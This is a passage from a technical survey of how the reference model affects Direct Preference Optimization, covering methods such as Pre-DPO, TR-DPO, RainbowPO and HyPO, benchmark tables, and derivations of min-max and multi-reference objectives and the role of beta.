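To illustrate the guide's effect with invented numbers, suppose the SFT model has a margin of −20 on each of two pairs and β is 0.05. The first run raises one pair's margin to +10, but the other's falls to −40 because training on the rest of the data pushes it down. The second run then starts with weights of σ(1.5) = 0.82 on the first pair and σ(−1) = 0.27 on the second, whereas ordinary DPO would give both 0.5. The second run therefore initially puts more weight on pairs that the first run learned.

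As a hedge, giving the second pair a low weight helps if its label is wrong, but if the label is right and the original reference was wrong, the method down-weights a pair that needed more training. Pre-DPO therefore relies on the assumption that most hard pairs are bad.

Pan and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, searching over β and the learning rate for every method. They trained the Base models on UltraFeedback's original responses and the Instruct models on responses those models had generated. The LC scores were as follows.

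| Starting model | DPO | DPO guided by the DPO model | SimPO | DPO guided by the SimPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain is 2.5 points. All eight differences are gains, though several are too small to mean much alone. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, since a second epoch of ordinary DPO on the two Llama models gave 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for the guided run.

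The paper also claims that a guide works best on pairs it has already seen. To test this, it split UltraFeedback in half, trained a guide on each half, and applied both guides to both halves using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On one half, the guide that had seen the data gave 13.9 and the other gave 12.9, against 11.6 for plain DPO. On the other half, the figures were almost the same, at 14.1, 13.8 and 13.9 respectively, so the test barely supports the claim, though it is plausible.

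The best β was larger with a guide in most settings, for example 0.2 instead of 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B Base. Liu and colleagues had seen the same shift in a small experiment that anticipated Pre-DPO. They used their best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference and trained the SFT model again. At β = 1 the new model scored 16.75, half a point above its reference. At the other four values of β it scored between 14.80 and 15.20, below the reference. These results are less encouraging than those in Pan and colleagues' table, but Liu and colleagues tested no values between 0.1 and 1, the range that contains one of Pan and colleagues' best values.

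An ablation by Yuan and colleagues also supports this. Their method, HyPO, normally uses a SimPO-trained reference from the same model family. When they used the ordinary reference instead, LC fell by 5.4 points on Llama-3-8B Base and by 4.2 on the Instruct version.

### Letting the reference follow the policy

Gorbatovski and colleagues are concerned with a different problem, overoptimisation, in which answers get worse as the policy moves away from the reference. DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, so the lost probability must go to other, unlabelled texts. As the policy's margin outgrows the reference's, the DPO weight approaches zero and the loss surface becomes flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that a policy that has started to shift probability to unlabelled texts then has trouble recovering.

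Their remedy, TR-DPO (TR for trust region), updates the reference during training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update averages the two models' parameters at every step:

new reference = a · policy + (1 − a) · old reference,

where a lies between 0 and 1 (the paper writes it α). After a hard update, Δ_θ equals Δ_ref again and every pair returns to weight one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes the problem as a stale reference whose KL penalty grows until it dominates the loss. DPO has no separate penalty term, so it is more accurate to say that the training signal fades.

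The first experiment illustrated the idea with a tiny network trained on a single preference pair. DPO shifted some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair, while TR-DPO reduced their share.

On Llama-3-8B Base, trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate (LC) rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. On the Instruct version, it rose from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard updates. The DPO figures come from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper. The experiments replicated that paper's setup but did not rerun its DPO baseline, so part of the nine-point gain on the Base model may reflect differences between the two training pipelines.

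A second set of experiments compared TR-DPO with DPO on dialogue and summarisation, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose between the two methods' outputs. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of 12 comparisons. Three of the four losses were in summarisation, including both runs at 12 billion parameters.

Hard updates help with pessimistic pairs, but if training reached its optimum before each update, weakening the constraint with a smaller β would help equally. By Chen and colleagues' formula, every round would add the same preference term, which is proportional to 1/β, to the margin, so k rounds would give the same policy as a single run with β/k. In the earlier example, with 80% agreement, β = 0.1 and a reference margin of −20, the margin would rise to −6 after one round and +8 after two. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Each round also reinforces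 wrong labels.

Any further advantage has to come from the path that training takes, and the TR-DPO paper reports such an advantage. Among Pythia-2.8B models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO models higher than the DPO models once that divergence was large. One such matched pair used β = 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO. The chosen and rejected responses both kept higher probabilities under TR-DPO, which fits the leakage account. The ratings cover only 150 deliberately provocative prompts.

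The calculation above gives the same threefold difference in β for hard updates with τ = 512, since an epoch on that dataset has about 1,256 steps and therefore three rounds. The match may be a coincidence, because the experiments used the same β for soft updates.

The method is sensitive to its settings:

- On Llama-3-8B Base, τ = 32 was best, at 27.7, and τ = 256 gave 20.3. Soft updates with a = 0.1 or 0.2 fell below the DPO baseline.
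- On Pythia-2.8B in dialogue, τ = 64 lost to DPO by 51% to 30%, and only intervals of 256 or more clearly won.
- With a = 0.9, or τ below 16, training became unstable.

The number of updates per run doesn't explain why one setting was the best and the other clearly failed, because the counts are similar. One epoch of UltraFeedback has about 478 steps, so τ = 32 gives 14 updates, while τ = 64 on the dialogue data gives 19.

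The best soft setting on Llama was a = 0.8. If the update happens at every step, as the paper states, the reference trails the policy by only about a quarter of a step, so Δ_θ and Δ_ref stay almost equal and every pair keeps a weight near one half. Pan and colleagues criticise frequent updates in general for weakening the regularisation and evening out the weights. At a = 0.8, TR-DPO is closer to removing the reference than to improving it. This prevents premature satisfaction, but it also means that the loss never down-weights pairs the policy has already learned.

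*TUR-DPO* (2026) compares a frozen reference with a slow moving average. The average has a coefficient of 0.995, which usually means that each update gives the old reference parameters 99.5% of the weight. With the moving average, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 62.8 instead of 62.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 45.1 instead of 44.7 on open question answering. Calibration also improved slightly. The paper recommends the moving average, but gains of 0.4 points are weak support for it.

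Updating the reference also means that the original model no longer limits how far errors can accumulate. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference stops being a reliable anchor. To check for this, *ATLAS* (2026) trains in phases and replaces the reference only after a scoring test on a random subset of recent prompts. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, even with perfect labels, the process can cycle indefinitely if raters' preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and both the reference and the sampled responses follow the policy.

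TR-DPO increased training time by only 3% to 4% in Gorbatovski and colleagues' measurements. But the trainer can't compute the reference margins just once, before training, and must keep the reference model in memory.

### Mixing the reference with a constant

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, start from the success of SimPO, which puts a constant in place of the reference margin. They consider the SFT reference too conservative but still informative, so they keep a fraction of it. Write Δ̄_θ and Δ̄_ref for the margins computed from average log-probabilities per token, and s for the share of the reference that survives. The loss is

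−log σ( β Δ̄_θ − s β Δ̄_ref − (1 − s) γ ).

With s = 0 the method is SimPO, and with s = 1 it is DPO with length normalisation. An error in Δ̄_ref enters the loss multiplied by s, so the method shrinks every reference margin towards a common value, much as statisticians do with noisy estimates. It is the most direct hedge against noise among the methods here, although the paper doesn't present it as one.

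The constant γ is justified by imagining a good policy that prefers the chosen response by that margin on every pair. No such policy can exist if the data rank three responses to one prompt and include all three pairs, because the margin between the best and the worst would have to equal both γ and 2γ. The loss doesn't need the policy to exist, so this only affects the interpretation.

The experiments use one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained for three epochs on pairs built from its own responses. Mixing helped only when combined with length normalisation. It raised LC from 44.27 to 47.45 when added to length-normalised DPO, but lowered it from 41.88 to 40.18 when added to plain DPO. One plausible reason is that summed margins vary so much with length that no single constant suits them all.

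The evidence for mixing is weaker in the complete method, which also scales the loss by the model's uncertainty about each pair. With GPT-4 as the judge, the complete method scored 51.66 with mixing and 50.52 without it. When Llama-3-70B was the judge instead, the version without mixing scored slightly higher, at 64.64 against 63.94.

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting a constant while keeping the whole reference margin, but this did not help DPO, with or without length normalisation. They conclude that SimPO's γ substitutes for the reference rather than adding a requirement on the policy.

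The trainer can also mix several real models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) covers how to weight them.

### The methods side by side

The papers above use different baselines, so their gains are hard to compare. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues retrained several of the methods in a single setup, with one epoch on UltraFeedback. These are the LC scores.

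| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Average | 30.7 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 |

Both methods that change the reference beat DPO on every model. TR-DPO leads DPO by 7.5 points on Llama-3-8B Base, somewhat less than in the original paper, mainly because the DPO baseline here is six points stronger. But neither method beats SimPO on average, and SimPO uses no reference. Much of the benefit may come from loosening the constraint to stay close to the original reference, and what replaces that reference may matter less.

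The comparison is limited because it was part of a test of a rival method, covers only two values of β for standard losses (0.01 and 0.1), and does not include Pre-DPO.

### Current practice and the scale of the evidence

The default reference model has changed little. In 2025, Pan and colleagues described the usual setup as starting both the policy and the reference from the SFT model and keeping the reference frozen throughout training. *TUR-DPO* still called a fixed SFT reference canonical in 2026, and the 2026 learning-rate study mentioned earlier also depends on a frozen reference. Moving references are easy to try, since TRL, a widely used open-source training library, includes TR-DPO, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. These sources don't establish what the leading commercial labs do.

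The experiments still mostly use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The largest policies trained to test these methods were the 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, on which TR-DPO had mixed results. Yuan and colleagues trained a newer 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only with DPO, SimPO and HyPO. The 70-billion-parameter Llama served only as a reference. Liu and colleagues say that their findings may not hold at larger scale, and the 2026 papers leave that question open.

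## How to write uncertainty about the reference as a min-max objective

Every experiment in the previous section uses one fixed reference or one fixed blend. With a min-max objective, the trainer instead lists the references that might be right, called the uncertainty set, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In robust optimisation, this worst case is described as the choice of an adversary who has seen the policy.

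No published method appears to write uncertainty about DPO's reference model as a min-max objective. The closest methods hold the reference fixed and let the adversary vary something else. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies the probability that raters prefer one response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) varies the implicit reward, taking the lowest value in an ensemble. Except where a paper is cited, the calculations below are derivations from the DPO and RLHF objectives, not published results.

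### An interval around each reference margin

The reference enters the DPO loss as one number per pair, so the simplest uncertainty set is an interval. Suppose the right margin r lies somewhere between Δ_ref − ε and Δ_ref + ε. The loss −log σ(β(Δ_θ − r)) rises with r, because a higher r leaves the policy with more to beat. The worst case is always the top of the interval, and the robust loss is

−log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref − ε)).

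Without the inner maximisation, the objective is DPO with a constant target margin. For the earlier pair, with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1, setting ε = 2 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.693 and the gradient weight from 0.12 to 0.5, the same values DPO gives a pair at the start of training.

People already train with this loss under other names. In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues subtract a constant h = 10 from the margin difference. They call this constant a home advantage and justify it as extra learning pressure. Subtracting it also gives the worst case over an interval of radius 10.

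The effect of uncertainty about the reference depends on the shape of the loss. It pushes a DPO policy further, but doesn't change the policy margin that IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, aims for on a labelled pair. IPO penalises any distance between Δ_θ − Δ_ref and a fixed target. An error of up to ε in the reference margin can shift this difference by up to ε in either direction, so the same policy margin still minimises the worst-case loss.

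### The reference or a neutral one

A trainer may suspect that the reference is uninformative on some pairs. The uncertainty set then has two members, the computed margin Δ_ref and a neutral margin of zero. The adversary picks the larger, so the worst case replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref), which gives the HyPO loss. On the pair above, this loss is −log σ(−1) = 1.313.

A reference is neutral here if it assigns the two whole responses equal probability. The uniform reference that Wu and colleagues discuss is neutral only if the responses are equally long. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the uniform reference's summed margin is about −1,176.

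Yuan and colleagues reached the clipped margin by looking at gradient weights. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reaches a smoothed version by adding a constraint to RLHF: the policy's margin must be at least γ on every pair. In the resulting loss, the reference margin becomes

(1/τ) · log(e^(τΔ_ref) + e^(τγ)),

which approaches max(Δ_ref, γ) as the smoothness parameter τ grows. (The paper writes the same quantity as Δ_ref plus a correction.)

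However, the loss pushes the margin higher than the constraint requires. Suppose Δ_ref = −3, γ = 0 and the reward adds 1.4 to the optimal margin. The constrained optimum is then 0, the smallest margin the constraint allows. The loss can't use the true reward, so it raises the reference margin to 0 and the preference then adds 1.4, giving a final margin of 1.4. The paper accepts this as a conservative choice.

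### How much freedom the adversary has

Real raters disagree, and the answer then depends on how often the adversary may change its choice of reference. For the same pair, with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and ε = 2, if 80% of labels favour y_w, plain DPO has its optimum at −3 + log 4 = −1.61.

Suppose first that the adversary must fix one r for the pair, whichever response a rater prefers. A high r makes the majority's labels harder to fit and the minority's easier. With u = Δ_θ − r, the average loss is

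log(1 + e^(−u)) + 0.2u.

The policy does best at Δ_θ ≈ −1.25, where the two ends of the interval, r = −1 and r = −5, give the same average loss.

If the adversary may instead choose afresh for each label, it uses r = −1 on labels favouring y_w and r = −5 on labels favouring y_l. The optimum satisfies

0.8 · σ(−Δ_θ − 1) = 0.2 · σ(Δ_θ + 5),

which gives Δ_θ ≈ 0.11. The policy now ranks the pair correctly. The gap between the two adversaries widens with the radius:

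| The adversary chooses r | Optimal Δ_θ, ε = 2 | Optimal Δ_θ, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| never (plain DPO) | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| once per pair | −1.25 | 3.02 |
| once per label | 0.11 | 8.10 |

The per-label adversary is incoherent, since no single reference model can favour y_l by both 1 and 5. But subtracting ε on every example produces exactly this adversary. Because most datasets contain each pair only once, the conflict arises mainly between similar pairs with opposite labels, which the policy has to fit with the same parameters.

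The HyPO loss has the same property. On this pair, it uses a margin of zero for labels favouring y_w and the reference's full margin for labels favouring y_l, and the optimum is 1.12. If the adversary had to choose a single margin for the pair, either −3 or 0, the optimum would be 0.10.

Neither adversary moves the optimum if raters split evenly, and both move it towards y_l if most labels favour y_l. The interval hedge therefore exaggerates the majority preference in the labels. This helps when the reference wrongly contradicts the labels and does harm when the reference is right.

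A third adversary chooses one of several complete reference models for the whole dataset. The robust loss is the largest of the average DPO losses computed with each model. Computing it requires a column of reference margins for each model and a set of weights that shift towards the model with the highest current loss. Because the loss rises with the reference margin, the worst case tends to be the model that already agrees best with the labels, so the hedge trains mostly against that model.

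### Why a KL ball around the reference fails

Robust methods often use a KL ball, the set of all distributions within a given KL divergence ρ of a nominal one. For the reference model, the ball would contain every model π′ with KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ρ, but the resulting objective can't be trained.

A rejected response of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8 per token has probability e^(−160), or about 3 × 10^(−70), under the reference. A model that never writes this response but otherwise matches the reference, apart from rescaling, has a KL divergence from the reference of about the same size, so it lies inside any ball a trainer would think of using. But its log-probability for the rejected response is minus infinity, which makes its margin for the pair infinite and the worst-case loss infinite for every policy.

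Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref ‖ π′) does not solve the problem. Removing a response now makes the divergence infinite, but lowering its log-probability by m adds less than m · e^(−160). A radius of 0.01 therefore allows m to reach about 3 × 10^67.

Ruling out very small probabilities doesn't help either, because the adversary can raise the probability of the chosen response instead. Raising it from e^(−240) to e^(−10) adds about 0.01 to the original divergence and 230 to the margin.

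KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the response's probability, but the DPO loss uses the log-ratios of two very improbable responses without that weighting, so a bound on KL divergence can still allow large errors in the loss. A KL ball over the preference data avoids this problem because the adversary can change only how much each pair counts. A workable set for the reference has to limit the log-ratios directly. If every response's log-probability may be wrong by at most ε/2, the margin may be wrong by at most ε, which gives the same interval as before. A short list of actual models also works, as long as each gives every response a reasonable probability.

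### Hedging the policy across several references

One can also apply the worst case to the RLHF objective instead of the DPO loss. Given K candidate references π_1, …, π_K, the trainer maximises over policies the smallest value of

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_i).

For a single prompt, the solution takes four steps.

1. The worst reference is the one farthest from the policy in KL divergence. The adversary can equally well choose weights α_i that add up to one and maximise the weighted sum of the divergences, since a weighted average never exceeds its largest term.
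2. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights. A minimax theorem therefore allows the trainer to swap the order: find the best policy for given weights, then the worst weights.
3. For given weights, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the best policy is proportional to π_1^(α_1) · … · π_K^(α_K) · exp(r/β). This is the usual RLHF optimum with the references' weighted geometric mean in place of π_ref. The value it achieves is β times the logarithm of the sum of these products over all responses.
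4. The worst weights are those that minimise this value. It is a convex function of the weights, so the search has no false minima.

The paper fixes the weights in advance and has no adversary, so the min-max problem combines its theorem with a standard argument.

A small example shows what the hedge does. It has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and uses β = 1. Reference A gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and reference B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The last two columns show the RLHF objective under each reference.

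| Policy | Probability of the better response | Objective under A | Objective under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained against A | 0.92 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| trained against B | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| geometric mean, equal weights | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| worst case over A and B | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The robust policy puts a weight of 0.86 on B, the reference that gives the better response less probability, and ends up equally far from both references. It has the best guarantee, but it has learned nothing from the reward, because any reward difference up to log 4 ≈ 1.39 in either direction leaves each response at a probability of 0.50. Beyond that, it matches the policy trained against whichever reference gives the better response less probability. With a difference of 2, for example, it gives the better response a probability of 0.65.

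Without a reward, the solution is already known in information theory. *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2022) describes it as the one point on the path of geometric means between two distributions that is equally far in KL divergence from both. The paper finds the weight by bisection, which also works with a reward unless one reference gets all the weight.

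Finding the worst weights exactly requires a sum over all responses, which is infeasible for a language model. But once the weights are fixed, the DPO derivation still holds, because the normalising constant of the geometric mean cancels between the two responses. The reference margin becomes the weighted average of the candidates' margins. A trainer could alternate between two steps, though this procedure is untested. The first step runs DPO with the averaged margins. The second estimates the policy's KL divergence from each reference on newly sampled responses and moves weight to the reference with the largest divergence.

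A single bad candidate can dominate the result. If B gives the better response a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the robust policy gives it only 0.19. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* notes that, in the extreme case, the geometric mean gives zero probability to any response that one of its references rules out. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) finds that even with a single reference, the KL penalty can grow large enough to break training where the reference assigns very low probabilities. A worst-case objective selects for such low probabilities, so the list of candidates should contain only models that the trainer would accept as the sole reference.

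*Distill What You Trust* (2026) uses the same geometric mean to combine several teacher models, but gives more weight to the more reliable teachers. In the example, an adversary instead gives most of the weight to the model that opposes the reward, regardless of that model's quality.

An older paper, *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024), maximises a lower bound on the several-reference objective, which leads to a harmonic mean of the references instead of a geometric one. For whole responses, the harmonic mean is almost the same as the lowest probability. If two equally weighted models give a response log-probabilities of −160 and −200, the log of the geometric mean is −180 and the log of the harmonic mean is −199.3.

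The method isn't a worst case for the DPO loss, although this makes it look like one. A low reference probability for the rejected response does make the pair harder to satisfy, but a low one for the chosen response makes it easier.

### Two hedges that pull in opposite directions

The interval and the several-reference objective can both be called "robust to the reference", but they change the policy in opposite ways. We can compare them using the same two references, A and B, and the same reward difference of 1, which means that 73% of labels favour the better response under the Bradley–Terry model.

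| Objective | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|
| DPO loss, worst reference for each label | 0.88 |
| DPO loss, worst reference for the pair | 0.76 |
| neutral reference, no adversary | 0.73 |
| RLHF objective, worst reference | 0.50 |

The difference comes from what the adversary maximises. The DPO loss measures how well the policy's improvement over the reference explains the labels. Its worst case for a typical label is a reference that already agrees with that label, because the policy must then favour the label even more strongly to show an improvement. In the RLHF objective, the reference determines the penalty for moving away from it, so the worst case is a reference that makes this penalty large.

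Taking the worst case over several references resembles what the KL penalty already does. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) interprets such a penalty as a worst case over changes to the reward. Using several references also guards against centring the penalty on the wrong model.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a less favourable assessment of this kind of protection, calling KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge". KL regularisation limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward but does not improve the reward.

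The clipped margin or the interval therefore suits a trainer who worries that the reference suppresses good answers. The several-reference objective is better for a trainer who worries that the policy will drift into text that would have low probability under a sensible model, and using the wrong method for either problem makes that problem worse.

### Setting the radius

The effect of ε depends on its size relative to 1/β. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the interval raises each pair's initial weight from one half to σ(βε), which is 0.73 for ε = 1/β and 0.95 for ε = 3/β. At the larger value, nearly all pairs get the same weight, and the reference has little influence until the margins change a lot.

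The spread of the reference margins is usually far too large to use as ε. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports a standard deviation of 46.69 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on an UltraFeedback-based dataset. With β = 0.1, an interval of that radius gives every pair an initial weight of 0.99. In addition, ε is meant to capture how uncertain the margin is on a single pair, whereas the standard deviation measures how much pairs differ from one another, and much of that variation comes from length.

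A second reference gives a more relevant measure. The trainer repeats supervised fine-tuning with another random seed or another sample of the data, then measures how much the margin changes on each pair. Conformal prediction turns these differences into a radius with a known coverage rate. To cover 90% of pairs, the trainer sorts the absolute differences between the two runs on 99 calibration pairs and uses the 90th smallest as ε. A new pair drawn from the same source as the calibration pairs will have a difference within ε at least 90% of the time.

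*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) also builds its uncertainty set by conformal methods, but instead of choosing the reference, its adversary chooses a latent variable that determines the preference probabilities. The policy maximises the average worst-case log-likelihood over that set.

This calibration measures only the variation between fine-tuning runs. If every run gives fluent wrong answers a higher probability than awkward correct ones, the margins will agree closely and ε will be small, even though all the runs are wrong. Refitting cannot reveal this shared bias, so the trainer needs external labels or an external judge to detect it.

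A single ε for all pairs is also crude. Errors add up over tokens, so the radius should grow with length. Le and colleagues use a relative band, though their purpose is to keep training stable. They clip each additional reference's log-probability to within a set percentage of the first reference's. With a 10% band, a log-probability of −160 under the first reference allows values from −176 to −144.

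CPO (constrained preference optimisation), the main method in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, also adjusts the added margin to the pair. It subtracts

γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

from the scaled margin difference in the DPO loss, so the target is higher when the reference finds both responses improbable. That is equivalent to an interval whose radius is this term divided by β. Taken literally, with response probabilities around e^(−160), the term would be astronomically large. The paper's setting of γ = 0.25 gives a moderate target only with something like per-token averages.

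Margins also grow during training, so a fixed ε matters less over time. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) trained seven models with DPO and found margins between 204 and 1,540 after 3,000 steps. An added margin of 10 is small compared with margins of several hundred, so much of its effect must come early in training or on pairs that remain difficult.

### When the hedge costs more than the error

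Suppose a pair has a right reference margin and the computed one differs from it by an error e, negative when the reference is too pessimistic. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the plain DPO optimum is wrong by e as well. An added margin moves the optimum by some amount s towards the response that most raters prefer. If that is the chosen response, the error becomes e + s. Averaged over pairs, the squared error is

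(variance of e) + (mean of e + s)².

The best s cancels the mean error but leaves the variance unchanged. A constant margin can therefore correct a reference that is too pessimistic on average, but it can't protect against noise. If the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5, adding s = 5 doubles the mean squared error from 25 to 50. Averaging the margins of four independently trained references would instead reduce it from 25 to about 6.

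The clipped margin is more likely to help against noise. Even if the errors average zero across all pairs, they tend to be negative among pairs with very negative computed margins, because negative errors helped make those margins so low. Clipping raises these margins, which moves them in the right direction on average, but it doesn't lower margins that noise has made too high.

Experiments with constant margins have also had mixed results. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, subtracting a constant did not help DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge. DPO scored 15.72 with a fixed margin and 16.39 without one. Each policy was trained only once, so the difference means little, but there is no sign of a gain. Removing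 the home advantage from HyPO, however, lowered its scores by 1.5 points on average.

An added margin should do better when the reference is biased. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* also tests this in the experiment mentioned earlier, which damaged a Llama-3-8B-Instruct reference by training it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The share of pessimistic pairs rose from 53% to 60% as the damage increased.

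| Data used to damage the reference | DPO, LC | CPO, LC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

These large differences are the best evidence that an added margin can compensate for a bad reference. But the starting policy was damaged too, so anything that moves it further from its starting point might have helped. A smaller β is the obvious alternative to compare.

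The drawback of the several-reference hedge is easier to see in terms of regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the one the trainer would have chosen knowing which reference was right. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses worst-case regret in place of worst-case value for uncertain rewards, and a trainer can apply the same criterion to references. In the example with A and B, the worst-case policy has a regret of 0.59 if A is right and 0.02 if B is. Trusting A has a worst-case regret of 0.58, so by this measure the hedge does no better than guessing that A is right.

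The policy that minimises the worst-case regret gives the better response a probability of 0.71, with a regret of 0.18 under either reference. Averaging the two references with equal weights gives a similar probability, 0.73. When the candidate references are about equally plausible, plain averaging may therefore provide most of the protection without an adversary.

Existing experiments with several references use fixed or adaptive weights rather than adversarial ones, and their results conflict on whether the extra models help. Le and colleagues tested their method on three small preference datasets, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B chat models as the policy and second reference, then swapping their roles. The method had a higher mean accuracy than DPO in all six comparisons, for example 97.2% against 93.9%, but several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On a set of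 general language benchmarks, the average gain over DPO was 1.2%.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* reports the opposite. Its experiments used 5,000 pairs to train a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers, ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every method that combined references, for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, only one combined method beat ordinary DPO. Le and colleagues' original weighting failed on UltraFeedback within five batches because the gradients became undefined.

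Le and colleagues measure accuracy with the implicit reward, which includes the reference, while the later study uses the policy's own log-probability per token. Neither accuracy figure shows whether the generated answers improved.

The later study concludes that the reference serves mainly as a check on grammatical coherence and that the choice among reasonable references matters little. If so, there is little reference error to hedge against, and hedging can easily do more harm than good. But the study trained a very small model for only 100 to 200 updates, and Liu and colleagues found that changing the reference could move the AlpacaEval score of 7-billion-parameter policies by several points.

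## Setting β when the reference is noisy

The objectives in the previous section all add something to DPO. A trainer can also hedge with β, which already controls how much the reference counts. Two interpretations of β in terms of robust optimisation lead to opposite advice. The first is a theorem that a large β protects the policy against a wrong reward. The second is that DPO is itself a robust method, and that a noisy reference calls for a small β. This second interpretation uses the term "robust" loosely, though experiments give its advice some support.

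### What the KL penalty already protects against

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* shows that a KL penalty is equivalent to an adversary who changes the rewards. For a single prompt, let d(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, with a negative d(y) raising it. The adversary can pick any changes that satisfy

sum over y of π_ref(y) · exp(d(y)/β) ≤ 1.

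For any policy π, the lowest average of r − d that the adversary can force is exactly the RLHF objective, the average of r minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). To see why, take any permitted d and subtract β · KL from the policy's average of d. The result is β times the policy's average of

log(π_ref(y) · exp(d(y)/β) / π(y)).

The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most the logarithm of the sum above, which is zero or less. The adversary therefore can't take away more than β · KL. It takes away exactly that much by choosing

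d(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The paper gives the penalty a weight of 1/β, so its β is the inverse of DPO's, and a large value means a weak penalty. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), an earlier paper, proves a more general duality for convex penalties, in which the penalty sets the adversary's budget.

The earlier example with reference B shows the adversary at work. The rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1.

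| | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Trained policy's probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Worst-case reduction, d | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Reward after the change | 0.30 | 0.30 |

After the worst change, both responses are worth 0.30, so the policy can't gain by shifting probability between them. Its RLHF objective is also 0.30. A policy that always gave the better response would get a reward of 1 if the rewards were right, but its worst-case value is 1 − log 5 ≈ −0.61. Keeping the reference unchanged guarantees 0.20.

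The guarantee holds only for reward changes in the permitted set, where the adversary must offset a lower reward for one response with a higher reward for another. If the better response's true reward were 0.30 and the other's were still 0, the change would fall outside this set, and the policy would earn only 0.12, less than the guaranteed 0.30.

### A hedge that trusts the reference

The reference appears in the adversary's constraint and determines which rewards the adversary can reduce most. The adversary can reduce the reward of a single response y by at most β log(1/π_ref(y)). In the example, this limit is 1.61 for the better response and 0.22 for the worse one. Reference A swaps the two probabilities, so the limits swap too, although the evidence about the rewards is unchanged.

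If the reference gives a good answer too low a probability, the hedge therefore allows that answer's reward to fall further. If reference B gave the better response a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.20, the limit on this fall would rise from 1.61 to 6.91, and the trained policy would produce that response only 0.3% of the time. Response length has a similar effect. With β = 0.1, the reward can fall by up to 16 for a response with a log-probability of −160 and by up to 24 for one with −240, even if the responses differ only in length.

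Raising β increases all of these limits. This protects more against a wrong reward, but the same mechanism also gives a wrong reference more influence.

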